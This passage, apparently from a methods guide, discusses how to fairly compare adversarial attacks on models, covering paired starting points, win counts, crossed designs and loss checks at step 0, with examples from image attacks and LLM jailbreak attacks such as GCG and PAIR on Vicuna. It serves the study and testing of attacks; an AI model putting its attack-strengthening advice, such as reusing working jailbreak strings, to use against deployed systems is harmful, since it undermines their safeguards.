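A beats B at starting points 1 and 3, B beats C at 1 and 2, and C beats A at 2 and 3. Each attack beats the next by two to one, so the counts produce no ranking, and all three attacks have the same average loss of 2. Condorcet found the same kind of cycle in elections, where a majority can prefer each of three candidates to the next. Because of such cycles, each paper in a series can report a win over the previous attack even though the last attack loses to the first. Testing all the attacks from the same starting points would reveal the cycle.

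### Counting only the starts where an attack succeeded

Researchers sometimes compare attacks only at starting points where one of them succeeded, which makes the sample depend on the results. In the invented table, A wins by 5 to 0 at the starting points where A succeeded and by 5 to 3 at those where B succeeded. All three of B's large wins are at starting points where A failed, so selecting A's successes removes them.

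There can be a good reason for such a filter. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* wanted to compare how many queries its attack needed with the number needed by two older ones, NES and Bandits. An ordinary average covers only an attack's own successes, which can penalise the stronger attack. If it breaks difficult images just before reaching the query limit, those high counts raise its average, while a weaker attack simply fails on the same images and leaves them out. The paper therefore added an average over only the images that NES, the weakest of the three, had broken. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images and a limit of 20,000 queries, the results were:

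| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, images NES broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 2,872 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 520 |
| New attack | 48.0% | 1,261 | 247 |

The last column, which the paper calls a fairer measure, brings the attacks closer to a shared set of images. But it covers less than a third of the images, and these are probably the easier ones, since even the weakest attack broke them. When each attack's queries are averaged over the images it broke, the new attack needed 33% fewer than Bandits. It needed 53% fewer on the images that NES broke, but that figure applies only to those images.

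The filter also doesn't guarantee that the averages for all attacks cover the same images. In another test on 1,000 ImageNet images, where the attacks had to produce a chosen label, NES succeeded on 99.7% and Bandits on 92.3%. NES must have succeeded on at least 74 images where Bandits failed. Yet the average for Bandits is 26,421 queries with or without the filter, which suggests that both averages exclude its failures.

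An average can include every image if each failure is counted as using the full query limit. On CIFAR-10 this gives averages of about 14,900 queries for NES, 13,000 for Bandits and 11,000 for the new attack. The order stays the same, but the new attack's advantage over Bandits shrinks to about 15%, because both attacks fail on more than half of the images. These averages depend strongly on the limit, so it should reflect how many queries a realistic attacker could make. A head-to-head count can also include every image if the attack that succeeds with fewer queries wins and two failures count as a tie.

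### Counting how often an attack is best

Some papers that compare several attacks count how often each one gives the best result. The 2019 paper that introduced FAB, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, reported this count alongside measures of each attack's shortfall from the best result. It tested six MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers at five limits on the change to each pixel, giving 30 cases. In each case, it recorded the classifier's accuracy under each attack, so a lower figure is better for the attack. The shortfall is the number of percentage points by which an attack's result was worse than the best one in that case.

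| Attack | Times best | Average accuracy | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB, 100 restarts | 17 | 45.47% | 1.25 | 17.1 |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 12 | 46.07% | 1.85 | 10.7 |
| DAA, 50 restarts | 8 | 60.67% | 16.45 | 49.0 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 58.81% | 14.58 | 78.1 |

FAB was best most often and had the lowest average accuracy, but its worst result was further from the best attack's result than PGD's worst was. A tester who can run only one attack and wants to avoid a serious miss might therefore choose PGD. The measures conflict even more clearly in the bottom two rows, where DAA was best in eight cases and DeepFool in none, but DeepFool was slightly stronger on average.

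A lopsided count can also come from small differences. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with changes measured by straight-line distance, PGD was best in 14 of 15 cases and FAB in one. FAB's shortfall averaged only 1.53 points and was at most 3.4, so the count alone would make PGD look far superior.

These are counts of cases, not starting points. The five limits for each classifier use the same model and images, so the 30 results are not independent, and a sign test on them would overstate the evidence. The counts add up to 37 rather than 30 because the paper credits every attack that ties for the best result.

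The count also depends on which attacks are compared. FAB with ten restarts was best 13 times, but the paper excluded the 100-restart version from that comparison. If it had been included, the 100-restart version would have taken most of those wins, even though the ten-restart version's own results would have been the same. Adding a near copy of an attack can therefore lower that attack's count without changing the other attacks' counts.

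### Why attacks that win from different starts work better together

For someone testing a model, the inputs on which only one of two attacks succeeds can matter more than which attack wins overall. In the results from Nguyen and colleagues, GCG and PAIR each succeeded on 17 of the 50 requests to Vicuna, according to the model judge, so at least one of them succeeded on between 17 and 34 requests. The table for McNemar's test can narrow this range because it includes the number of requests on which only one attack succeeded, which can't be worked out from the two success rates.

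Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend combining the attacks separately for each example. Let *f* be 1 if the model still answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with *a*(*x*) for the input that attack *a* produces from example *x*. The measure is then

meanₓ minₐ *f*(*a*(*x*))

This measure takes the minimum over attacks for each example before averaging, so an example counts as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. The result is the model's accuracy against an attacker who can try them all. It is never higher than the accuracy under the best single attack, though Carlini and colleagues say the two are often very close in practice. It can also rank two defences when each does better against a different attack, provided both are tested under the same limits.

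The same calculation works for losses. Taking the higher loss at each of the ten starting points in the invented table gives an average of 1.363, compared with 1.176 for A and 0.855 for B. Combining the attacks doesn't improve on B's success rate, however, because B alone breaks all eight inputs that either attack breaks.

Running both attacks also uses twice the budget of running one. As with PAIR's three templates, a fair comparison uses repeated runs of the better attack, in this case two runs from different random starts.

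Inputs that only one attack breaks can also reveal a fault in the test. An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that uses only the model's outputs, so it should almost always do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues say there should be very few inputs where only the gradient-free attack succeeds. If there are many, the defence is probably hiding useful gradients, and the researcher should look for what those inputs have in common and improve the gradient attack. Comparing overall success rates could miss this problem, because a gradient attack can have the higher rate and still fail on a whole group of inputs that the other attack breaks.

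Sheatsley and colleagues plot the model's accuracy under each of their 576 attacks against a budget that combines the size of the change to the input with computing time. At each budget, they take the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy, and they call the resulting combination the Pareto Ensemble Attack. They then rank the individual attacks by the area between each one's curve and the ensemble's. A small area means that an attack stays close to the best available result across the range of budgets.

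None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget, and the rankings changed with the model. In one test on MNIST, the ten best attacks on an ordinary classifier had a median rank of 445 on a classifier trained to resist them. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of attacks describes the strongest attacker better than any single attack.

The Pareto Ensemble Attack still understates what a combination can do, because it uses only one attack at each budget for all the examples. Suppose two attacks each break a different half of the images at a given budget. The Pareto Ensemble Attack leaves the model with 50% accuracy, while the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommend gives 0%. However, reaching 0% requires running both attacks on every image, so the attacker would need the computing time for both.

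## Paired comparisons when the starting points differ

In a head-to-head count, the two runs in each row of the results must start from the same input. If the inputs differ, one attack may reach a higher loss because of where it started. A results file rarely shows whether the inputs differ, because it usually lists an example's name and two losses but not the inputs at step 0.

### How pairs that look matched come to differ

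The most obvious mismatch occurs when one attack starts from test examples and the other from random examples. A researcher could number both lists from 1 to 100 and put the results in one table, but photograph 17 and noise image 17 would be unrelated. The two kinds of start represent different populations of inputs. The permitted sets also differ, so the two losses in each row of the table are lower bounds on different maxima.

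A mismatch in starting points is harder to notice when both attacks receive the same photograph and one of them adds a random offset. Even when both use a "random start", they may draw their offsets from different distributions. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) introduced an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. On CIFAR-10, this attack started from random offsets of up to 0.25 per pixel, or about 64/255. The paper compared it with PGD at limits between 1/255 and 10/255, and PGD's random starts normally lie inside the limit. The new attack could therefore start more than six times as far from the photograph as PGD.

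An attack may also start from a solution that an earlier search found. After its restarts, Matyasko and Chau's attack improves the best result for another 500 steps. This adds 1% to the total number of steps if there were 100 restarts of 500 steps each, but doubles the total if there was only one run. The extra steps are a bigger problem when one attack starts from the other's solution. If attack B starts where attack A finished and keeps its best result, B can't lose. Ten wins to none would then show only that more steps helped, and A might have gained as much from the same number of extra steps.

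Different filters can break the pairing too. Suppose a filter removes starting point 1 from attack A's column of the invented table but not from B's, and a program then pairs the columns by position. A's result from point 2 is now paired with B's result from point 1, and every later row is also off by one. These nine mismatched pairs give A five wins and B four, whereas correctly matching starting points 2 to 10 gives A seven wins and B two. Pairing results by an identifier for each starting point prevents this error.

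Averages over each attack's own successes can also cover different examples. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports the average size of each attack's successful changes. On an MNIST model trained to resist small changes to every pixel, the average was 0.508 for DeepFool and 0.326 for FAB. Matyasko and Chau later found similar averages on this model, 0.528 and 0.327, and reported that DeepFool was the only attack that did not succeed on every image. DeepFool's average therefore left out some images that FAB's included. Those images were probably hard, so leaving them out should have lowered DeepFool's average. It was still much higher than FAB's, so the ranking is probably correct in this case.

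### Equal seeds are not equal starts

A random seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers a program draws. Two attacks with the same seed draw the same sequence only if they use the same generator, and they start from the same input only if they also use the numbers in the same way.

Suppose the random sequence from a seed begins 0.62, 0.17, 0.88. Attack A uses 0.62 to set the offset of the first pixel. Attack B uses 0.62 to pick a target class and 0.17 to set the offset of the first pixel. Every pixel then has a different offset in A than in B, although both attacks use the same seed.

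The starting points can also match on the first photograph but differ on the second if attack B uses random numbers during its search and attack A does not. Stopping early on examples that an attack has already broken can have the same effect, because it changes how many random numbers the program has used. Saving the starting inputs and giving the same copies to both attacks is safer.

A researcher can also create a mismatch by picking the best start after the runs have finished. The paper on FAB compares several step sizes for PGD by plotting the model's accuracy at each iteration. For each step size, it shows the best of ten runs from random starts. This treats the step sizes equally, but two curves may come from different starts, so the gap between them can reflect luck in the starts as well as the effect of step size.

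### Two published comparisons

The same paper compares PGD and FAB with equal budgets but different starting points. It plots a model's accuracy against the number of passes, with one run of each attack per image, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. An iteration takes two passes in PGD and three in FAB, so 150 iterations of PGD line up with 100 of FAB. However, PGD starts from a random point near the image, while FAB starts from the image itself.

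The paper concludes that FAB usually gets good results within a few iterations, often faster than PGD. This claim is about the early part of the curves, where the starting point matters most. A random offset may put PGD ahead on some images and behind on others. The effect on the average may be small, since AutoAttack's random offsets changed its results very little in the tests by Melis and colleagues. But those tests measured the final success rates of a sequence of strong attacks, so they don't show what happens in the first few steps of a single run. The plots fairly compare the two attacks as people normally run them, but they are weaker evidence that FAB's search rule is faster.

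In a similar experiment, Matyasko and Chau compared their own attack with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without restarts. They switched off random starts for both attacks to reduce variation. PGD has to run separately for each size of permitted set, so they ran it at five sizes in a row and gave both attacks the same total number of gradient queries per image. If PGD broke an image at one size, they counted it as broken at the larger sizes too.

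Given enough queries, the new attack did better than PGD on every model and for every way of measuring the change. But it started slowly. Matyasko and Chau attribute this to the search, which adjusts the image and the weight on causing an error at the same time. They could speed it up by changing the initial value of that weight. Neither attack had a random offset, so a worse starting point is not a plausible explanation.

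An experiment without random offsets supports a claim only about searches that start from the original image. Matyasko and Chau's main experiment used random starts. On CIFAR-10, with 100 restarts for each attack and a limit on the change to each pixel, the models' average accuracy was 30.83% under the new attack and 31.65% under PGD. The new attack therefore led with both kinds of start, though by less than a percentage point in this test. On the reduced ImageNet, with ten restarts, PGD was slightly ahead, with an average accuracy of 27.39% against 27.54% under the new attack. The experiment without random starts did not include that dataset.

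Matyasko and Chau also compared single runs of their attack and FAB. Their attack found smaller changes on average in 14 of 18 cases, but the runs were not matched in the same way because they started differently. Their attack used a random start, which also influenced the wrong class it moved towards, whereas FAB's first run starts from the original image and looks for the nearest class boundary.

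### How mismatched pairs can reverse a count

In the invented table, attack A wins at seven of the ten starting points. Suppose someone loses the record of which runs belong together and compares every run of A with every run of B, making 100 pairs. The number of B's ten results that each result of A beats is:

| Attack A's loss | Results of B that it beats |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 1 |
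| 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 2 |
| 0.78 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 6 |
| 1.05 | 8 |
| 6.00 | 10 |
| Total | 35 of 100 |

Attack A wins 70% of the matched pairs but only 35% of all possible pairs, so counting all pairs instead of matched ones changes the winner from A to B, even though the losses are the same.

The reversal happens because most of A's leads are small and appear only when A and B are compared on the same input. Once the pairs are mixed, the outcome depends on how high each attack's losses usually are. Eight of B's ten losses are at least 0.75, while five of A's are 0.55 or lower, so a randomly chosen loss from B is usually higher than one from A.

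Randomly pairing each result of A with a single result of B, as happens when a file is shuffled, is just as misleading. A wins 3.5 of the ten pairs on average, with a range of one to seven. B wins more pairs than A in about 88% of the possible shuffles, and A wins six or more in fewer than 1%.

Both figures are correct, but they estimate different probabilities. The matched figure, 7 in 10, estimates the chance that A reaches a higher loss than B when both start from the same new point. If their starting points are drawn independently, the estimated chance is the unmatched figure, 35 in 100. A researcher who wants to know which search makes better use of a given starting point needs the matched figure.

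Treating the 100 pairs as independent also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from only 20 runs, each of which appears in ten pairs. A sign test on 65 wins to 35 would give *p* ≈ 0.004, whereas a rank test that treats the runs as two separate groups of ten gives *p* ≈ 0.28.

### When the start matters more than the attack

A mismatch can also produce a large lead for the worse attack. Suppose the true success rates are:

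| | From test examples | From random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 70% | 40% |
| Attack B | 75% | 45% |

B is better by 5 percentage points from either kind of start. But if one team runs A from test examples and another runs B from random examples, A appears to lead by 25 points, 70% to 45%. The lead is the sum of two differences:

70 − 45 = (70 − 75) + (75 − 45) = −5 + 30

The −5 is the effect of using A instead of B, and the 30 is the effect of starting from test examples instead of random ones. If the teams swapped starts, B would lead by 35 points, 75% to 40%, which exaggerates its real advantage of 5 points.

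Collecting more data doesn't help. With 10,000 runs of each attack, the estimate would still be about 25 points, but with a much narrower interval. A significance test could then correctly reject the hypothesis that the two rates are equal, but the difference would come from the starting points.

### Running each attack from each kind of start

The remedy is a crossed design, in which both attacks run from both kinds of start:

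1. Draw a set of test examples and a set of random examples, and save the exact inputs.
2. Run both attacks from every saved input, with the same model, size of permitted set, budget and success criterion for each kind of start.
3. Compare the attacks separately for each kind of start, using the matched pairs.
4. Subtract one difference between the attacks from the other.

The result of step 4 is the interaction, which measures how much the comparison between the attacks depends on the start:

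interaction = (A from test − B from test) − (A from random − B from random)

In the example this is −5 − (−5), or 0, so the choice of start changes both success rates but not the gap between them. Other results call for different conclusions:

| A's lead from test examples | A's lead from random examples | Interaction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | −5 points | 0 | B is better by the same margin from either |
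| +15 points | +3 points | 12 | A is better from either, but by more from test examples |
| +10 points | −15 points | 25 | A is better from test examples and B from random ones |

In the last row, averaging the two leads would put B ahead by 2.5 points, which isn't accurate for either kind of start. The paper should report the two results separately and not call either attack better overall. Shahgir and colleagues found this kind of reversal between MPCAttack and MAttack-v2 on ObjectNet, with an interaction of 5.4 points.

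An interaction like the one in the middle row needs more care because the scale's upper limit can cause it. If both attacks succeed on nearly every random example, neither can lead by much there. Making the test harder for both attacks, for example by shrinking the permitted set, would show whether A's lead is still larger from test examples.

An interaction also takes more data to estimate than a single lead, because it includes the random error of both leads. If the two leads are equally uncertain, estimating the interaction as precisely as either lead takes twice as many starting points of each kind. In the 70%, 75%, 40% and 45% example, with 100 starts of each kind and no gain from pairing, the standard error of the interaction is about 9 points, so an estimate of zero would be consistent with a true interaction of up to about 18 points in either direction.

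When the random start is an offset around a photograph, all four runs can share the same photograph. The researcher can calculate the interaction for each photograph, average the results, and resample whole photographs to get a confidence interval for the average. This isn't possible when the run starts from pure noise, because a noise image doesn't correspond to any particular photograph.

The full design is unnecessary if the claim concerns only one kind of start.

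### A crossed comparison of PGD and FAB

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack*, tested their method of preparing starting points by running PGD and FAB from two kinds of start each. They treat the last layer of a classifier separately from the rest. This layer receives a list of numbers that represents the image and separates the classes with flat boundaries, so the distance from an image's representation to each boundary is easy to calculate.

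1. Pick a random point in the permitted set around the image.
2. Find the class boundary nearest to its representation.
3. Change the image by one gradient step that reduces the distance to that boundary, and project it back into the permitted set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if the budget allows, then begin the ordinary attack.

They used four restarts of 25 iterations and counted the preparation steps as part of the 25. Here are three of the results, given as the model's accuracy under attack, so lower is better for the attack:

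| Dataset and defence | PGD, usual start | PGD, prepared start | FAB, usual start | FAB, prepared start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adv_regular | 74.09% | 61.48% | 21.61% | 17.53% |
| CIFAR-100, overfit | 18.39% | 17.71% | 21.87% | 19.53% |
| CIFAR-100, Pre-train | 28.35% | 25.50% | 26.04% | 25.26% |

In the top row, the prepared starts lowered accuracy by 12.6 points under PGD and by 4.1 under FAB. Yang and colleagues explain that FAB already estimates where the nearest boundary is at each step, so a start chosen using the boundaries gives it less new information. This explanation fits most of their results, but in the middle row the prepared starts helped FAB more than PGD (2.3 points versus 0.7), so the effect may depend on the model as well as the attack.

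The bottom row shows the reversal from the invented example in real results. FAB beats PGD when both have their usual starts, and by a quarter of a point when both have prepared ones. But PGD from a prepared start (25.50%) beats FAB from its usual start (26.04%). A paper that reported only those two numbers would rank PGD above FAB, when PGD at best ties with it.

However, some of the difference between the two attacks' gains may arise because PGD received five preparation steps and FAB only one. The comparison between the attacks also gives both 25 iterations, which by the FAB paper's count allows FAB about 75 passes per restart and PGD only 50. It is more reliable to compare each attack's result from prepared starts with its own result from the usual starts.

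The figures for single models may also be unreliable, because in long stretches of the published tables the results change very little and very smoothly from one defence to the next, as they would if they were running averages over several models. This wouldn't change the direction of the main effect, since prepared starts lowered accuracy in every row for both attacks.

Choosing good starting points can improve results as much as switching to a new attack. In a 2025 study, the same attack scored 91.2% from prepared starting points and 71.2% from random ones.

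### Checking the loss at step 0

Researchers can test whether two attacks share a starting point by checking that their losses are equal before either attack changes anything. They should calculate both losses with the same loss function, even if the attacks maximise different ones, and with the same copy of the model.

The check catches most of the mismatches described above, because the losses at step 0 will normally differ if one attack adds an offset or the rows of one file are shifted by one place. It also catches some errors that comparing the saved image files would miss. For example, one program may scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and another to between −1 and 1, so the model receives different inputs from the same file.

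Three details can make the check give the wrong result. Many programs first record the loss after the first step, when the attacks have already moved apart, so the researcher may have to add a line that records it before that step. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the check needs a small tolerance, such as one part in 100,000. If the model adds random noise, the researcher has to use the same noise for both measurements or average many measurements.

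Equal losses don't prove that the inputs are equal. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.99% on a photograph and 99.98% after a random offset. The losses are 0.0001 and 0.0002, and a log that prints three decimal places shows 0.000 for both. It is better to also check that the largest difference between corresponding pixels is zero. For a language model, the researcher should compare the token sequences as well as the text, because two programs can split the same text into different tokens.

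The check should cover every row, because attacks that share the first starting point may not share the later ones. A paper can report the result in one sentence, giving the number of pairs and the largest difference in loss at step 0.

### Gains from step 0

If the runs have already finished and their starting points turn out to differ, subtracting each run's loss at step 0 from its best loss gives its gain. Comparing gains only partly removes any advantage a run got from its starting point.

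Suppose both attacks search the permitted set around the same photograph. Attack A starts at a loss of 0.20 and reaches 1.40, while attack B starts from a random offset at 0.90 and reaches 1.50. A has the larger gain, 1.20 to 0.60, but B has the higher final loss. If the highest loss in the permitted set is 1.60, each attack achieved about 86% of its possible gain, which was 1.40 for A and 0.70 for B, so neither seems to have searched better. If the highest loss is 2.00 instead, A achieved about 67% of its possible gain and B about 55%. The researcher doesn't know the highest loss, so they can't tell from the gains which search was better.

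The starting point affects both how much the loss can still rise and how quickly an attack raises it. The loss may be steeper at one starting point than at another, so the same search rule can make faster progress from there. Subtracting the loss at step 0 doesn't correct for this difference in speed. When one attack starts from photographs and the other from noise, the permitted sets also differ, and so do the highest losses within them.

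Comparing attacks by how much they raise the loss also favors those that start at a very low loss, because they have more to gain. A researcher could therefore improve an attack's score by starting it from the inputs that the model handles best. This isn't useful for testing a model, since the loss can rise a lot while the model still classifies the input correctly.

Gains are unnecessary when both attacks start from the same point, because subtracting the same starting loss from both final losses changes neither the difference between them nor the head-to-head count. Gains alter a comparison only when the starting points differ, which is also when they are hardest to interpret.

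A more careful correction is to fit a curve for each attack that predicts the final loss from the loss at step 0, and compare the attacks at equal starting losses. This can help if the two sets of starting losses cover a similar range. If all of attack A's starting losses are below 0.5 and all of B's are above 1.0, the comparison depends entirely on extending the curves beyond the data used to fit them.

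Gains are still useful for describing one attack, because they separate the loss added by the search from the loss that was there before it began. The success rates without any search in the work of Shahgir and colleagues serve a similar purpose. But to rank two attacks when the saved inputs are available, rerunning one attack from the other's starting points is much better than adjusting the old results.

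### When choosing the start is part of the method

Requiring both attacks to start from the same input is wrong when an attack's main contribution is how it chooses its starts. That requirement would remove from the experiment the prepared starts of Yang and colleagues, the pasted patches of Diehl and colleagues, and the learned starts of Shahgir and colleagues. It would also remove FAB's restarts, which build on its earlier runs.

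Some attacks limit which starting points a comparison can share. Matyasko and Chau mention that one method, ProxLogBarrier, must start from an input the model already gets wrong, whereas theirs can start anywhere. The two therefore can't both start from the original photograph. They could both start from a misclassified input, but if that input lies in the permitted set, Matyasko and Chau's attack has already succeeded at step 0.

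In these cases, it makes sense to compare whole methods. Both methods receive the same photograph, or the same goal for a language model, along with the same target model, permitted set and budget, and each chooses its own starting point. The runs are paired by example or goal rather than by starting point. The researcher can still count wins and use the tests for matched pairs, with one result per method for each example or goal.

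The result estimates how often one complete method will beat the other on a new example. A tester choosing between programs needs this estimate, but it can't show whether the winner has a better search rule or a better way of choosing starts. A researcher who claims a better search rule also needs runs from shared starts. When the methods allow it, a crossed design, which runs each search rule from each method's starts, can compare both the complete methods and their search rules.

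All computation used to choose a start for a particular example should count towards the budget, in the same unit as the search. Yang and colleagues compare 5 preparation steps plus 20 attack steps with 25 attack steps. This is a good model for PGD, because a preparation step needs about as much computation as an attack step. They also report that PGD succeeded in fewer iterations with more preparation steps. Such a result shows a saving only if the iteration count includes the preparation.

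If a method fails to find a usable starting point for an example, that example should stay in the comparison and count as a failure for that method, for the reason illustrated by the narrow distribution in Pigmans's thesis.

Reusing solutions from other examples can make the results dependent on one another. For example, if an attack on a language model starts each search with the string that worked on the previous request, the result for request 10 depends partly on the result for request 9, and a different order of requests could give a different count. It is simpler to find a reusable string on separate requests before the test and start every search from it. The researcher should report the computation used to find the string, since an attacker would need it too.
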